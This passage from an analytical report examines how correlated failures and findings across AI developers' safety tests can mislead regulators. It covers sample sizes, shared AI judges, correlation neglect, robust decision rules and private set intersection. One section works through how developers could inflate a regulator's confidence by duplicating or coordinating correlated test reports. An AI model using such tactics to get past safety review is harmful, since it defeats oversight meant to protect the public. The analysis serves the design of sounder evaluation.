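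A thousand tests can therefore detect a correlation of 0.3 but not measure it well. About 5% of the time, they would produce no joint failures despite that correlation. If A failed ten tests and B failed three of the same ones, the interval for the share of A's failures that B also had would be 0.11 to 0.60. If failures occurred once in 10,000 tests, about 100,000 shared tests would be needed to expect three joint failures at the same correlation.

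For two models, the failure rates and the correlation are enough to work out how often both fail. Chen proves that for three or more, the failure rates and the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the models fail at once. He tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed the same 5.2% of the problems, while a standard model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, so the true figure could be between 3.0% and 8.1%. Still, a regulator that follows several developers could underestimate the risk of an industry-wide failure if it looked only at pairs.

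### Selected findings, shared judges and new models

Developers choose which of their findings to publish. Suppose A and B again hold ten findings each and share six, but each publishes a random half of its list. On average, A publishes five findings and B publishes matches for only 1.5 of them, so the sharing rate appears to be 30% instead of 60%. If each developer instead published only what it knew the other had also found, the rate would appear to be 100%. The published record could make the sharing rate look too low or too high, and collecting more of it would not correct the bias.

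What developers find also depends on who is searching. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, 62 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use involved no adversary, while 88 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products did involve one. Two developers that both learned mainly from outside researchers would probably know of many of the same attacks, but that overlap would be weak evidence that they had noticed the same everyday accidents.

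A shared evaluator can make two models' failures look correlated when they aren't. Many developers use one AI model to grade another's answers. Suppose two models each fail 1% of tests independently, but the same AI grader scores both and also reports a failure on 3% of the prompts whatever the answer, because those prompts look dangerous. The recorded failures of the two models then have a correlation of about 0.75, although the true correlation is 0. Wang and colleagues avoided this by having a program check whether files, payments or messages had changed.

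Using several AI judges reduces the problem less than their number suggests, because they share errors. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much evidence as 2.18 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. An AI judge might therefore overlook faults that it shares with both developers' models.

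Estimates also go out of date as companies replace their models. When Wang and colleagues ran the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 63 of their simulations, it caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. It caused no harm in five simulations where at least four of the earlier models had. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the correlation again after every model update. This is feasible for automated tests, but a developer that made ten serious findings a year would need about nine years to collect 93, and by then the companies would have replaced their models many times.

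### What can a regulator do without knowing the correlation?

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and two developers' reports, each correct 70% of the time, both say that it is safe. If their errors are independent, the probability that it is safe is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84.

If one report is a copy of the other, the probability is only 0.70. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.75.

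The correlation may also differ between safe and unsafe models. If the two tests err in the same cases when a model is unsafe but in different cases when it is safe, a model that passes both has only a 0.57 probability of being safe. At the other extreme, if the tests never both pass an unsafe model, passing both proves that a model is safe. Without information about the correlation, the regulator can't rule out either extreme.

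Many people would simply count the reports. This is correlation neglect, which *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) defines as treating each signal as independent even when the signals are correlated. According to *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) shows that a sender who can send many suitably correlated signals can lead a receiver with this bias to essentially any beliefs in each state, and so get the sender's ideal outcome.

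Suppose the developer in the approve-or-reject example, where the prior is 0.3 and the approval threshold is 0.5, uses a test that passes every safe model and fails only a tenth of the unsafe ones. A single pass barely changes the regulator's belief. But if the developer publishes nine copies of the result and the regulator treats them as nine independent tests, its belief rises to 0.53 and it approves. The developer would win approval this way 93% of the time. A regulator that reasoned correctly would approve at most 60% of the time, whatever test the developer used.

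Two developers seeking approval for a shared method could exploit the same bias with one report each. They would agree on a test that passes every safe method and about 65% of unsafe ones, and ensure that both their tests made the same errors. The regulator would believe that a method that passed both tests had a 0.5 probability of being safe, when the true probability was about 0.40. It would approve the method 76% of the time. The developers would gain from this coordination even though a regulator who knew about the copying would learn nothing from the second report.

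A cautious regulator can instead choose the rule with the highest guaranteed average payoff across all possible correlations. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) proves that with two states and two possible decisions, this rule uses only the best source. In the paper's example, a health agency must decide whether to give a Covid treatment to patients who have either Covid or flu. It knows how well a cough and a fever each indicate Covid, but not how often they occur together. A rule based on the cough alone guarantees an average payoff of 8.5, and no rule that uses both symptoms can guarantee more.

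For the two safety reports, suppose the regulator gains 1 by approving a safe model and loses 4 by approving an unsafe one, so it should approve only if it is at least 80% sure the model is safe. One favourable report isn't enough to justify approval. Approving whenever both reports are favourable would gain 0.065 per model on average if their errors were independent, but lose 0.25 if the reports were copies of each other. The rule with the best worst-case result is therefore to reject, even when both reports are favourable.

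That may be too cautious. Approving on two favourable reports is worthwhile if the correlation is below about 0.21 and is the same for safe and unsafe models. The regulator therefore needs good evidence that the correlation is below that level, not a precise estimate. Levy and Razin have studied a rule that could use such evidence. According to de Oliveira and colleagues, a decision-maker using the rule assumes an upper limit on the correlation, then considers the worst case within that limit for the reports received.

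With more than two options, the rule with the best guarantee may use several sources, each for the comparison it informs best. Suppose the regulator can ban a model, restrict it or release it fully. The prior probability that the model is safe is 0.5, and the regulator releases it fully if at least 80% sure of safety and bans it if less than 20% sure. A's test never passes an unsafe model but fails half the safe ones. B's test never fails a safe model but passes half the unsafe ones. The regulator should release the model fully if it passes A's test, ban it if it fails B's, and otherwise restrict it. This rule uses both tests without assuming anything about how their errors overlap.

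These rules assume that the regulator knows how accurate each report is and that developers won't change their reports in response. A developer that expected the regulator to ignore its report might stop testing. Or the two developers might compete to produce the report the regulator uses, as senders did in the earlier game where the receiver hears from only one of them.

### Could better data settle the question?

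The easiest remedy is for developers to use common test sets. Running Wang and colleagues' simulations on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47, so a regulator could require every developer to run them before each release and report the result of each simulation. Goel and colleagues likewise call for publishing models' answers to individual questions alongside overall scores. Such detailed results would provide much better estimates of correlated risks, at least for hazards common enough to appear in the tests.

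Developers may train their models to pass a common set of tests, so the regulator would have to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly. As with the shared tests proposed after the 2025 cross-tests, developers that relied only on the common set would also tend to miss the same hazards, so each should keep running its own tests.

To measure correlated discovery, an outside body could collect complete lists of both developers' findings and publish only the share of each developer's findings that the other also made. Its staff could decide when two differently worded reports describe the same flaw, and the dates would show whether the developers found it independently or one told the other. The body would have to combine findings over a long enough period to avoid revealing individual ones. If A had made only one finding in a quarter and the body announced that B had also made all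 of A's findings, A would learn that B knew about that flaw. A longer period would also give a better estimate, but the estimate would describe older models.

Developers that don't trust an outside body with their findings could compare them using a cryptographic method called private set intersection. Each developer, A and B, turns its findings into numbers, scrambles them with its own secret key and sends them to the other. B scrambles A's list again with B's key, shuffles it and sends it back, while A scrambles B's list again with A's key. The order of scrambling doesn't matter, so any finding that both developers hold now appears as the same number on both lists. A can count the matches but can't tell which findings they are or read the rest of B's list.

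In its basic form, this works only if both companies write down a finding in exactly the same way. With a numbered library of known attacks, each company could enter the numbers of the attacks that worked on its models. Matching new discoveries is much harder because two teams will describe them in different words. These are also the findings for which a developer most needs to know what its rival has.

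The method also doesn't verify that the entries are honest. A could enter one guess about what B has found, along with nine meaningless items, and learn from a single match that the guess was right. B could leave out its worst findings. To make such cheating harder, each company could register a dated, scrambled record of every finding at the time of discovery, and let an auditor later compare the records with the lists it submitted. The auditor would also need access to test logs and staff at both companies, to look for findings that neither had registered.
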